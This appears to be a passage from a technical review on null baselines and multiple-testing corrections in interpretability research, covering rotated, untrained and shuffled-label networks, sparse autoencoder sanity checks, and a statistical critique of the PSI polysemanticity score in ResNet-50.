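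Four years later, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested this claim with a score instead of by eye. They assembled a dataset called Broden, in which people had labelled images, mostly pixel by pixel, with 1,197 concepts such as colours, materials, parts and objects. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. The regions above the threshold form a mask M, which they compared with the region L that people had labelled with a concept:

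IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where a unit's mask and a concept's label overlap, divided by the area that either covers, with both areas summed over the images. A unit counts as a detector for the concept with which it has the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector.

Bau and colleagues applied this to the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on photographs of places. They then randomly rotated the layer's space and scored the 256 rotated directions in the same way. A rotation is a stricter control than 256 separate random directions because the rotated directions stay at right angles to one another and together contain the same information as the units. The rotated layer had 80% fewer distinct detectors. With partial rotations, the number fell gradually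 as the angle grew.

The rotation didn't make the layer less useful for classification, since later layers can undo it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) confirmed this in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study. They retrained AlexNet's top layers and reached 51.9% accuracy on the original activations and 51.7% on the rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times for each of two networks, one trained on places and one on objects. The number of detectors fell in both networks, but more in the one trained on places, which had more detectors to begin with.

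The results of the two experiments are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Szegedy and colleagues looked at a handful of the strongest responses, whereas Network Dissection measures the strongest 0.5% of positions and also counts the places where the concept appears but the unit does not respond. In an example from Zhou and colleagues that fits both results, the best combination of units for detecting heads had top patches that looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. Szegedy and colleagues had also cautioned that top images don't explain behaviour on the rest of the inputs.

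The judgement by eye had no baseline either, and people are good at finding something in common among ten handwritten digits, which share a few kinds of stroke. Network Dissection misses any feature that is not on Broden's list. Counting detectors above a fixed threshold can also exaggerate a decline, because a direction whose IoU falls from 0.05 to 0.03 disappears from the count. Neither problem seems likely to explain a loss of 80%, especially as the list and the threshold were the same before and after the rotation. Network Dissection has the better evidence, at least for AlexNet.

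PSI is closer to the earlier experiment. It keeps only 50 positions, whereas the top 0.5% of positions in 100,000 photographs with 49 positions each would be 24,500. PSI may therefore not separate units from random directions well, even if they differ clearly over the whole dataset. ResNet-50 also uses batch normalization, which rescales activations during training. Adding batch normalization to AlexNet noticeably reduced the number of detectors, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its axes more freely as it learns. If so, the advantage of units over random directions could be smaller in ResNet-50.

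### Networks with random weights

For the untrained-network baseline, the researcher builds the same architecture with random weights and runs every channel through the whole pipeline. ResNet-50 normalises its activations with stored averages, which the researcher must measure again for each random network. One network supplies 2,048 null channels for the last stage, but they all depend on the same earlier layers, so the researcher needs several networks to estimate how much the scores vary.

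A random network still preserves much of the structure of its images. Each filter computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so similar images produce similar activations whatever the weights are. A first-layer filter that happens to weight red and green positively and blue negatively gives high values for orange and yellow surfaces. Later layers mix many such filters, but a channel in the last stage may still favour photographs with a lot of orange. Its top patches could then include both goldfish and school buses. CLIP would separate these into clusters that match the classes, even though the network containing the channel was never trained.

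A unit can score far above shuffled labels but not clearly above units in an untrained network. As an invented example, suppose a trained channel has a Q of 0.50. Shuffling its cluster labels gives a mean Q of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.03, so its z-score is 10. Channels in untrained networks have a mean Q of 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.08, so against them its z-score is only 0.5. Shuffling breaks the link between clusters and classes, so the first result shows that the link is real. Random weights leave the link largely intact, because much of it comes from the images and from CLIP. The second result gives no sign that training strengthened it.

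A unit that fails this comparison may still have more than one meaning, because a channel in an untrained network can also respond to two unrelated things. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes this as unsurprising. An untrained network is therefore a good null for testing whether learning produced a unit's structure, but a poor one for testing whether the structure exists.

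In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) scored a direction by the average visual similarity of its top five images, using a measure they had checked against human judgements. They compared the 256 units in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small photographs with 256 directions found by k-means clustering of the layer's activations. The k-means directions scored higher, which they take as evidence that the network stores features across several units.

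Klindt and colleagues repeated the analysis on untrained networks and found a gap between units and k-means directions there too. Part of the k-means advantage is probably built into the method, since k-means groups images with similar activations, and such images tend to look alike. The gap would support a claim about learning only if it were larger after training than before. The result is compatible with the rotation experiment because k-means, unlike a random rotation, searches for good directions.

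Other vision methods have the same problem. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly drove a prediction, can still look plausible after the network's weights are randomised. Researchers have also found number-selective units in untrained networks.

Randomising only part of the network allows a narrower claim. Suppose the first three stages of ResNet-50 keep their trained weights and only the last is random. If a channel scores higher than this baseline, its score depends partly on what the last stage learned. Scoring higher than a fully random network does not show this, because the score could come entirely from what the earlier stages learned.

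### Networks trained on shuffled labels

A researcher can also shuffle the labels of the training photographs once, so that a goldfish may carry the label "umbrella", and train the network from scratch on these wrong labels. This takes much more computation than shuffling labels in the final score. Zhou and colleagues mention that convolutional networks can fit random labels, so the network can still learn the shuffled ones. The researcher then runs the pipeline on the new network and uses the true labels to compute Q.

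This baseline uses the same training procedure and photographs, but the labels are unrelated to what the photographs show. If a unit from a network trained on the correct labels scores higher, that supports the claim that learning the true classes matters. A comparison with a random-weight network can't support this specific claim, because any kind of training might produce the same difference.

A network trained on wrong labels has to memorise individual photographs, and some of its units may respond to just one or two of them. Neither the trained nor the untrained network has this side effect. The top patches should therefore come from photographs outside the training set, with at most one patch from each. The main obstacle is compute, because matching the 20 draws that PSI uses for its other nulls would take 20 full training runs.

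Networks trained without labels offer a rougher comparison that takes less work, since many already exist. Zhou and colleagues scored twelve such networks, most of them versions of AlexNet, trained on tasks such as solving image puzzles and predicting the order of video frames. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors, and the AlexNet trained to recognise places had the most distinct detectors overall. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors. What units detect evidently depends on the task, but these networks also differ in their training images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

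Checkpoints saved early in training are another baseline that takes little compute. In the AlexNet trained on places, detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images, or roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training photographs. Three further networks trained from different random starting weights ended with similar numbers of detectors. Object detectors of this kind therefore come from training and appear fairly consistently across runs.

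### Random baselines in language models

Researchers have used random baselines more systematically on language models than on vision networks. Text, unlike images, consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so the evidence doesn't transfer directly, but it gives a rough idea of how much information from its input a random network can pass on.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments with probes, simple models that try to read a property from a network's activations. In the first, probes used the activations of each layer of the language model BERT to predict whether a film review was positive. They did much better than random guessing on every layer. But when the same probes ran on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no trained layer was statistically distinguishable from the random ones, although the later layers showed a rising trend. When probes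 predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies.

The third experiment used a probe on Pythia-160m, a small model, to predict the latitude and longitude of named places. The probe explained about 45% of the variation using only the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and about 38% after those embeddings passed through layers with random weights. The last trained layers clearly exceeded the random-weight result, with a z-score of about 25. Even the raw embeddings had a z-score of about 100 against random guessing, so using that weaker baseline would have made it look as if the network had learned a map that was mostly present in its input.

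#### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's activations as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers use them because the resulting features often seem to have clearer meanings than single neurons. Heap and colleagues trained them on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions:

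- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place;
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token gets a fresh random vector.

For 100 features from each autoencoder, a second language model wrote an explanation based on texts that activate the feature. It then used the explanation to try to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance, which shows that the test can give low scores. The control's low scores also suggest that the high scores come from features that fire on one particular word, which are easy to explain. A random network can have such features because it gives the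 same token a similar vector each time.

Heap and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained model. It was generally lower in the randomised models and didn't grow in the same way, so their features remained tied to one or a few tokens. The explanation score couldn't detect this effect of training.

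The overlap isn't universal. Random models scored relatively poorly at the smallest sizes, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same kind of score separated trained from random one-layer models. The comparison can also depend on whether the null keeps the scale of the trained weights. On several measures, networks with random weights at that scale resembled the trained model more closely than the network before training did.

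#### Random features on a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder rather than the language model. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which determines the direction each feature adds back to the activations. In one baseline they fixed the encoder's vectors at random values, and in another they fixed the decoder's. In a third, they let the decoder's vectors change but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting values at 0.8 or more.

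Most experiments used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and 500 million tokens of text. The baselines scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on finding individual features that match known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted changes to the model's output. The interpretability scores come from a single run, so the 0.03 difference between them might not appear in another run.

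The third baseline is only partly random, because its vectors can still learn a lot. A vector that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√2,304, or about 0.02, so 0.6 is almost 29 standard deviations. Strong results from this baseline are therefore weaker evidence against autoencoders than strong results from the fully frozen ones.

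The fixed encoder is the closest match to the experiment by Szegedy and colleagues. Each of its features is a random direction in a trained network, with a learned threshold that suppresses weak activations. If such features get high interpretability scores, then either random directions are nearly as meaningful as learned ones or the score doesn't measure the difference. Korznikov and colleagues favour the second explanation. On artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation.

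#### Modes of a single neuron

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire study single neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Texts or images that look unrelated may involve the same computation, which is also a problem for PSI. To address it, Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drove each strong activation and which later neurons used it. They then cluster these small circuits, rather than grouping a neuron's inputs by what they look like, and call each cluster a mode. PURE, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, also clusters by what drives a neuron, but not by how later layers use its output.

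Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with a far larger causal effect than the others. Tigges and colleagues conclude that neurons are meaningful units of computation, though they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

Clustering circuits needs a baseline as much as clustering patches does, and the study includes random-direction baselines. If random mixtures of neurons also had one dominant mode, the small number of modes would reflect the tracing or the clustering, and would be no reason to prefer neurons. The case for neurons would be much stronger if the mixtures had many more modes.

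Other parts of the evidence also depend on the choice of comparison. Written descriptions predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, but the test compared those passages with random text. A description such as "mentions of Colorado" could do well on that test without distinguishing Colorado from Utah. The study also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, but this result may not hold for other models. When *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 models, the Gemma 3 models had to keep between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons, compared with 7.8% for Qwen.

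### The argument for computational nulls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that all such comparisons should be standard practice in the field. It treats an explanation of a network as an estimate from limited data, which needs a measure of uncertainty and a stated alternative. The alternative should be a computational null, a system that keeps the architecture but lacks the mechanism that the explanation describes. Interpretability researchers can rebuild a network with random connections in minutes, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

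The proposed test applies the whole method to every randomised network and calculates a p-value by the counting rule. With fully random weights as the null, the test only limits how often dead-salmon artefacts occur, so the paper's claim that none can remain is a little too strong.

The field arguably needs more statistics as well as better methods, because many of the better methods, such as limits on the complexity of probes, are already statistical remedies. Researchers have introduced them one at a time without applying them consistently. PSI would probably still need a null if it used a better encoder than CLIP.

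The paper also emphasizes usefulness, but points out that a test of usefulness can produce impressive numbers by chance. When Korznikov and colleagues tested targeted changes, for example, the random baselines did as well as the trained autoencoders. Comparison with a null is therefore relevant even to engineers who might judge an explanation only by whether it proves useful.

A more philosophical objection is that a network implements one true algorithm, which research should aim to discover. The paper doesn't dispute this, but replies that the evidence must then single out that algorithm, and often it can't. Suppose two internal nodes, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Removing either node alone leaves the behaviour unchanged, so "A produces the output" and "B produces the output" fit the evidence equally well. They are also equally simple, so preferring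 the simpler explanation doesn't help. Only a more detailed intervention, such as setting A and B separately, reveals that there are two routes. A comparison with random networks wouldn't settle this either, and the paper calls passing such a test a low bar.

The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. Researchers don't need a null to browse a channel's top patches for ideas, but they do need one to report what share of channels is polysemantic.

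According to the paper, the test is valid for any number of random draws, and 20 are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21, or about 0.048. That may be adequate for a single claim about a single unit, but it is far too coarse for picking out individual channels among 2,048.

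## Turning null scores into decisions about thousands of units

For each of 2,048 channels, PSI compares each of its three raw scores with 20 null scores. To turn these comparisons into a list of polysemantic channels, a researcher needs a p-value for each score, a correction for testing so many channels, and a rule for combining the results for the three scores. Twenty null scores are too few for most of these steps, and the number needed depends on the correction.

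### Why a Monte Carlo p-value is never zero

If b of the M null scores are at least as high as the real one, the Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (M + 1)

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains where the formula comes from. If the null hypothesis is true, the real score is one more draw from the null distribution, so it is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places in the ranking. With 20 null draws, it ranks first with probability 1/21 and in the top two with probability 2/21. The p-value is the probability of ranking at least as high as the real score did, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/(M + 1), the probability of ranking first.

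Many researchers use b/M instead. This is an unbiased estimate of how often a null score would be at least as high, but as a p-value it gives too many false positives. With 20 draws and a cut-off of 0.05, it accepts any score that at most one null score matches or exceeds, which happens by chance 9.5% of the time (2/21). It also produces zeros, which pass every correction for multiple tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example, with 30,000 genes and 1,000 permutations for each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if no gene had any effect. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) notes that a simple proportion works if the unshuffled data count as one of the draws.

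A shuffle that ties the real score counts toward b. If a channel's 50 patches come from 50 different classes, every shuffle gives the same Q as the real clusters, so b equals M and the p-value is 1.

More draws help only if there are enough different arrangements to draw from. Suppose a channel's patches come from ten photographs, five in each cluster, and the researcher shuffles whole photographs. Ten photographs can be divided into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so about one shuffle in 126 reproduces the real division. However many draws the researcher makes, the p-value will level off near 0.008 at best.

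### PSI's logistic score

PSI passes each component's z-score through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The result isn't a p-value or any other probability under the null hypothesis, though Gupta and Kumar interpret a result near 1 as high statistical significance. The table compares it with the p-value that the same z-score would have if the null scores followed a normal distribution with a known mean and standard deviation.

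| z-score | Logistic score | 1 − logistic score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.047 | 0.0013 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.00003 |

A logistic score of 0.95 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0016, not 0.05. A channel that just reaches p = 0.05 gets a logistic score of 0.84. For a single component, the function keeps the channels in the order of their z-scores, but no threshold on the logistic score has a known false positive rate.

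The z-scores are less reliable than they look because the mean and standard deviation used to compute them come from only 20 draws. If null scores are normally distributed, a z-score of 3 or more is about three times as likely by chance as the table suggests, and a z-score of 4 or more is about 15 times as likely. Among 2,048 channels without structure, one would typically reach 4.

A researcher can allow for this by using a t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, which also yields p-values far below 1/21. But such p-values depend on the shape of the null distribution's far tail, and 20 draws give almost no information about it. Silhouette scores that are each the best of four tries are unlikely to follow a normal distribution there.

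### Correcting for 2,048 tests

With 20 null draws per channel, a channel passes a cut-off of 0.05 only if its real score is higher than all its null scores. If no channel had any structure, about 98 of the 2,048 channels (1 in 21) would still pass. All would have a p-value of 0.048, so the p-values couldn't separate strong candidates from weak ones. Brainder, a website on brain-imaging methods, describes a similar problem in images with thousands of tests, where ties among the most extreme results make a correction less powerful.

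#### Bonferroni

The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests. For 2,048 channels it becomes

0.05 / 2,048 = 1 / 40,960 ≈ 0.000024

Each channel without structure then has at most this probability of passing. The probabilities for all 2,048 channels add up to at most 0.05, so the chance of one or more false positives in the layer, called the family-wise error rate, is at most 5%.

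To get a p-value this small, a channel needs at least 40,959 null draws, none of which reaches its real score. The whole layer needs about 84 million draws. This may be feasible for Q, where each draw only shuffles 50 labels, but it takes a lot of computing for S, where each draw needs new clusters, and it is infeasible for a null that requires training a network for each draw.

#### Benjamini–Hochberg

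Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argue that researchers often don't need to avoid every single error. They propose limiting the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false positives among the tests declared positive. (If no test is positive, the share counts as zero.) For N tests and an allowed rate q, their procedure is:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
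2. Compare the i-th smallest with i × q / N.
3. Find the largest i for which the p-value does not exceed this limit.
4. Declare that test and all those with smaller p-values positive.

With N tests, a cut-off at p lets through at most about N × p false positives. If i tests pass, the estimated share of false positives among them is N × p / i. The procedure sets its limit by choosing the longest list for which this estimate is at most q.

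Benjamini and Hochberg apply their procedure to a trial that compared two treatments for heart attacks on 15 outcomes. The four smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019 and 0.0095, and the last of these was for deaths. Bonferroni's cut-off is 0.05/15, or 0.0033, so only the first three results are significant. Their procedure compares the fourth p-value with 4 × 0.05/15, or 0.0133, so the difference in deaths is significant too.

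For a list of 200 channels out of 2,048, the limit is 200 × 0.05/2,048, or 0.0049. This takes 204 draws per channel, because 1/205 is just below the limit. If 200 channels have real structure and score higher than all their null draws, about nine of the other 1,848 will also score higher than all of theirs by chance. The list then has about 209 channels, of which about 4% are false.

With exactly 204 draws, a single null score at or above a channel's real score can exclude the channel even if it has real structure. Using 999 draws is safer because a channel can have up to three such null scores and still meet the same limit.

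With PSI's 20 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, which meets the limit only when the list has at least 1,951 channels. The procedure would therefore declare either nearly the whole layer positive or no channels.

The choice of correction depends on how much harm an error would do. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend their correction for screening, for example of chemicals that might become drugs, where some false leads are acceptable but too many would burden the next stage. Picking channels for closer study is a similar task. If an argument depends on one particular channel, Bonferroni is the better choice.

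### Correlated units

Channels in the same layer share all the earlier layers, and some have many top photographs in common, so their scores are correlated. This doesn't change the average number of false positives, but it makes the actual number much less predictable. If 2,048 channels without structure are independent, the number that score above all 20 of their null draws has a mean of 98 and a standard deviation of about 10. If they instead form 64 groups of 32 exact copies that pass or fail together, the mean is still 98, but the standard deviation rises to about 55.

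Bonferroni remains valid under any correlation, because the probability of at least one error is never more than the sum of the individual error probabilities. But it is stricter than necessary here. With 64 groups of copies, there are only 64 distinct tests, so a cut-off of 0.05/64 would be enough.

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, extended the proof to a form of positive dependence. For one-sided tests with normally distributed scores, it is enough that no score from a true null correlates negatively with any other score. For all other cases, they show that the procedure still works if q is divided by

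1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

which is about 8.2 for 2,048 channels.

The condition concerns the channels' test scores, which need not be correlated in the same way as their activations. For example, two channels that rarely fire together may have unrelated silhouette scores. Channels that are near-copies select nearly the same patches and so get similar scores. This makes positive correlation more likely, but negative correlations are hard to rule out among thousands of channels.

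| Correction for 2,048 channels at 0.05 | Highest p-value that passes | Fewest null draws per channel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 19 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 200 discoveries | 0.0049 | 204 |
| The same, for any kind of correlation | 0.0006 | 1,679 |
| Bonferroni | 0.000024 | 40,959 |

Another option is to test groups of similar units before single ones. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) does this for a network that processes DNA sequences. The method uses separate data to arrange a layer's units in a tree, with strongly correlated units on the same branch. It tests the whole layer at 0.05, then tests each smaller group only if the group containing it passed. The cut-off for a group is 0.05 times its share of the layer's units, so a single unit still has to meet the Bonferroni limit.

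The test checks whether a group of units carries information about the outcome that the rest of the layer lacks. When two units are near-copies, the test can miss both, because neither adds much to what the other provides. In a simulation with pairs of such units, the method found a significant group within almost every pair at all sample sizes, whereas testing units one at a time needed at least 2,000 sequences. The common practice of ranking units by their average score and keeping the top ones selected at least one wrong unit in almost every run of the simulation.

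PSI scores each channel separately, so near-copies don't hide each other. A tree could still reduce the number of draws. A group of 16 channels, for example, would need 2,559 draws instead of 40,959, but the result would only show that at least one of the 16 has structure.

### Getting more from fewer draws

#### Pooling the null scores

Twenty draws for each of 2,048 channels make 40,960 null scores. Without further computation, the researcher can compare every real score with this whole pool, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/40,961, just below the Bonferroni limit of 1/40,960.

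Pooling null scores across channels is valid only if all channels share the same null distribution, and for Q they don't. The average Q after shuffling is 0.07 for the dogs and cars but 0.58 for the arbitrary split into five clusters. Pooling would bring back the bias that the shuffle removes, because the arbitrary split would look impressive and the perfect separation of dogs from cars, with a Q of 0.46, might not.

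The researcher can reduce this problem by converting scores to z-scores before pooling them, which assumes only that the null distributions have the same shape. However, none of a unit's 20 null draws can lie more than about 4.2 standard deviations from their own mean, because an extreme draw pulls the mean toward itself and increases the standard deviation. The unit's real score isn't used to compute either, so its z-score has no such limit and can easily exceed every null z-score in the pool. The researcher can avoid this mismatch by computing each null draw's z-score from the mean and standard deviation of the other 19 draws.

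Pooling null scores across channels is most natural when the null comes from untrained networks, because their channels don't correspond to particular trained channels. The pool should include several untrained networks, since channels within the same network aren't independent draws.

#### One null score per unit

Some methods control the false discovery rate without p-values. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses one called knockoffs to find features of a small language model that help predict whether a film review is positive. Each feature gets an artificial copy, which has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the reviews. A classifier then assigns a weight to every feature and copy, and each feature's score, W, is the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight.

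For a feature that adds nothing, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W below −t therefore indicates how many false positives there are above t. The method chooses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Enkhbayar selected 129 of 512 features with q at 0.1. The guarantee relies on a Gaussian model of the features, which is doubtful for activations that are often exactly zero.

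The same counting rule could work for a component of PSI, with W as the real score minus a single null score. If 200 channels had a W of at least t and nine had a W of −t or less, the estimated false discovery rate would be (9 + 1)/200, or 5%. Each channel has its own null distribution, so pooling is unnecessary. However, the channels must be independent, because near-copies would tend to have the same sign of W, making the count unreliable.

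### Requiring all three components

PSI multiplies its three calibrated scores. A score at chance level contributes 0.5, not 0, so the product can be high even when one score is not. Gupta and Kumar write that the multiplication "acts as a logical AND", but a logical AND would give a high result only if all three scores were high.

A channel at chance on all three components gets a PSI of 0.5³, or 0.125. A channel with two components close to 1 and the third at chance gets about 0.5, while a channel one standard deviation above chance on all three gets only 0.73³, or 0.39. PSI therefore ranks a channel with no evidence on one component above a channel with modest evidence on every component. The order would stay the same if the first of these channels were slightly below chance on its weak component.

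This matters most if one component is high for nearly every channel, as Ŝ would be with a separate rotation for each patch. The product is then 0.25 for a channel whose clusters match neither labels nor text, twice the supposed chance level.

A p-value for the product wouldn't solve the problem. Its null hypothesis would be that all three components are at chance, and rejecting that shows only that at least one of them isn't. Brain researchers have faced the same question when looking for areas active in both task A and task B. In *Valid conjunction inference with the minimum statistic*, Nichols, Brett and colleagues describe a widely available test that took the weakest of several effects and compared it with what would be expected if none were real. With three independent effects, three p-values of 0.36 would pass this test at the 0.05 level, because the chance of all three being that low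 when no effect is real is 0.36³, or about 0.047.

A rule that does require all three is to use the largest p-value:

p = max(p_S, p_Q, p_D)

Suppose Q is really at chance. The largest p-value can be below 0.05 only if p_Q is, and that happens at most 5% of the time, regardless of S and D. *Familial inference* (2022) traces this kind of test to Berger, who introduced it in 1982. Nichols and colleagues point out that it doesn't require the tests to be independent, which is important for PSI because its components all use the same patches, embeddings and clusters.

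| z-scores for S, Q and D | PSI | Largest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Very high, very high, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.68 | 0.023 |

The largest p-value goes into the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure like any other. For a ranking without p-values, the smallest of the three calibrated scores would also be closer to a logical AND than their product would be.

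Requiring all three components to pass reduces the test's power. *Powerful Partial Conjunction Hypothesis Testing via Conditioning* (2022) describes standard tests of this kind as highly conservative. If all three components are at chance and independent, a channel passes the 0.05 cut-off with probability 0.05³, or about once in 8,000 channels. The error rate reaches 5% only when one component is at chance and the other two are strong enough to always pass.

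Requiring all three may also be the wrong rule. A channel that responds to the faces and legs of a single breed of dog always has a Q of 0, so it can never pass. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021) covers tests for whether at least a given number of effects are real. One such test for whether at least two of three effects are real doubles the middle p-value. If the channel's p-values were 0.001, 0.004 and 1, the result would be 0.008, and the channel could pass.

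### What to report

A p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. With 500 patches instead of 50, the same slight match between clusters and classes would get a much smaller p-value. The z-score has the same problem, because the null distribution narrows as the number of patches grows. A report should therefore include an effect size, such as the silhouette minus its null average, or the adjusted mutual information for Q.

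Correcting for multiple tests cannot fix a misleading score. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (Majhi, 2026) tested whether the classes in image classifiers overlap less from one training epoch to the next. The first version of the score grew with the overall size of the network's features. Of 12,375 tests, 5,633 were significant, but every significant change in the first epoch was in the wrong direction because the features were spreading out. A version that didn't depend on scale gave 2,707 significant changes, of which 2,026 were decreases in overlap.

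The report should also name the null for each component and give the number of draws, since a p-value of 0.0049 may just be the lowest possible with 204 draws. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends showing how results vary with random seeds, datasets and analysis choices.

The number of tests should include everything the researcher tried. Someone who scores 2,048 channels with three encoders and keeps the best result for each has run 6,144 tests. A researcher who tests several layers can often control the false discovery rate in each layer separately. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that controlling the rate separately in several large families also controls it across all of them together, provided that the families don't consist only of true nulls. This doesn't hold for Bonferroni, so its correction must cover every channel in every layer.

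A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over repetitions of the whole study. It does not guarantee that at most 5% of a particular list is false, although Enkhbayar suggests reporting the 129 features in this way. It also does not apply to a selection from the list. If a researcher picks the 20 most striking channels from a list of 200, the ten or so false positives could all be among them.

Channels that miss the list may still have structure. The method didn't select about 75% of the features, and Enkhbayar concludes that these represent noise or spurious correlations, but a weak signal or too little data could also keep a feature from being selected. To estimate what share of channels has structure, a researcher can look at the high p-values. With 20 draws, a channel without structure has 11 chances in 21 of getting a p-value above 0.5. Suppose 770 of the 2,048 channels have p-values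 above 0.5. Then about 770 × 21/11, or 1,470, channels have no structure on that component, and the other 578, or 28%, do. Twenty draws are enough for this estimate but too few to identify any of the 578 individually.

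## What calibration has shown about false positives in vision networks

Gupta and Kumar measured the probability that a randomly chosen real channel in ResNet-50 outscores a randomly chosen null one, known as the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). They did this for layer 4, the last stage of the network, and layer 3, the stage before it. They did not estimate how many of the network's channels have structure.

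### What an AUROC of 0.987 implies

In Gupta and Kumar's table, PSI as a whole has an AUROC of 0.987 in layer 4 and 0.940 in layer 3. Their text gives 0.599 for layer 4, but this is probably a typo, since their introduction gives about 0.99.

A false positive is a real channel that lacks the structure but scores above some threshold. AUROC uses no threshold and treats all real channels as one group, whether or not they have the structure, so a high AUROC does not mean that few channels are false positives. Gupta and Kumar set no score above which a channel counts as polysemantic, so their results can't include a false positive rate.

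The AUROC does imply something about the share of channels with structure. Suppose the null is right, so that channels without structure score like null draws. Let π be the share of channels with structure, and suppose that these always score higher than null draws. The other channels do so half the time, which gives

AUROC = π + (1 − π)/2 = (1 + π)/2

If 10% of channels were polysemantic, even a perfect score would have an AUROC of only 0.55. An observed AUROC therefore requires π to be at least 2 × AUROC − 1:

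| Score | AUROC, layer 4 | Least share with structure | AUROC, layer 3 | Least share with structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.987 | 97% | 0.940 | 88% |
| Ŝ alone | 1.000 | 100% | 0.960 | 92% |
| Q̂ alone | 0.934 | 87% | 0.890 | 78% |
| D̂ alone | 0.874 | 75% | 0.820 | 64% |

Either at least 97% of the channels in layer 4 are polysemantic, or the null draws lack something that nearly all real channels have regardless of how many meanings they have. The second explanation is more likely. If Gupta and Kumar rotated each patch separately, almost any set of real photographs would beat their null for S. An AUROC of 0.987 would then be compatible with any share of polysemantic channels, including none. (The 0.599 in the text would require a share of only 20%, which is easier to believe.)

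In both layers, Ŝ alone separates real from null channels better than the full PSI does. Adding Q̂ and D̂, which are meant to make PSI more meaningful, therefore lowers the AUROC. This shows that AUROC is a poor way to judge PSI.

### Why layer 4 scores higher than layer 3

The median PSI in layer 4 is above the 75th percentile in layer 3. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions, gives a p-value far below one in a million. Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity emerges with depth, as the network packs complex concepts into fewer neurons.

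The scores almost certainly differ. But PSI also depends on how the patches are cropped and on what CLIP recognises, and both probably favour layer 4.

If Gupta and Kumar cropped to the full receptive field, layer 4 patches are whole photographs. The receptive field formula gives 291 pixels for layer 3, so a patch there contains the whole 224-pixel photograph only if it is centred near the middle, and a patch centred in a corner covers less than half of the photograph. Layer 4 patches are therefore more likely to show a complete object, which makes them easier for CLIP to group by class and match to a name.

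If the crops stop at the photograph's edge, several patches from one photograph are also identical in layer 4, but they usually differ in layer 3. Near-copies therefore inflate S and Q more in layer 4 than in layer 3.

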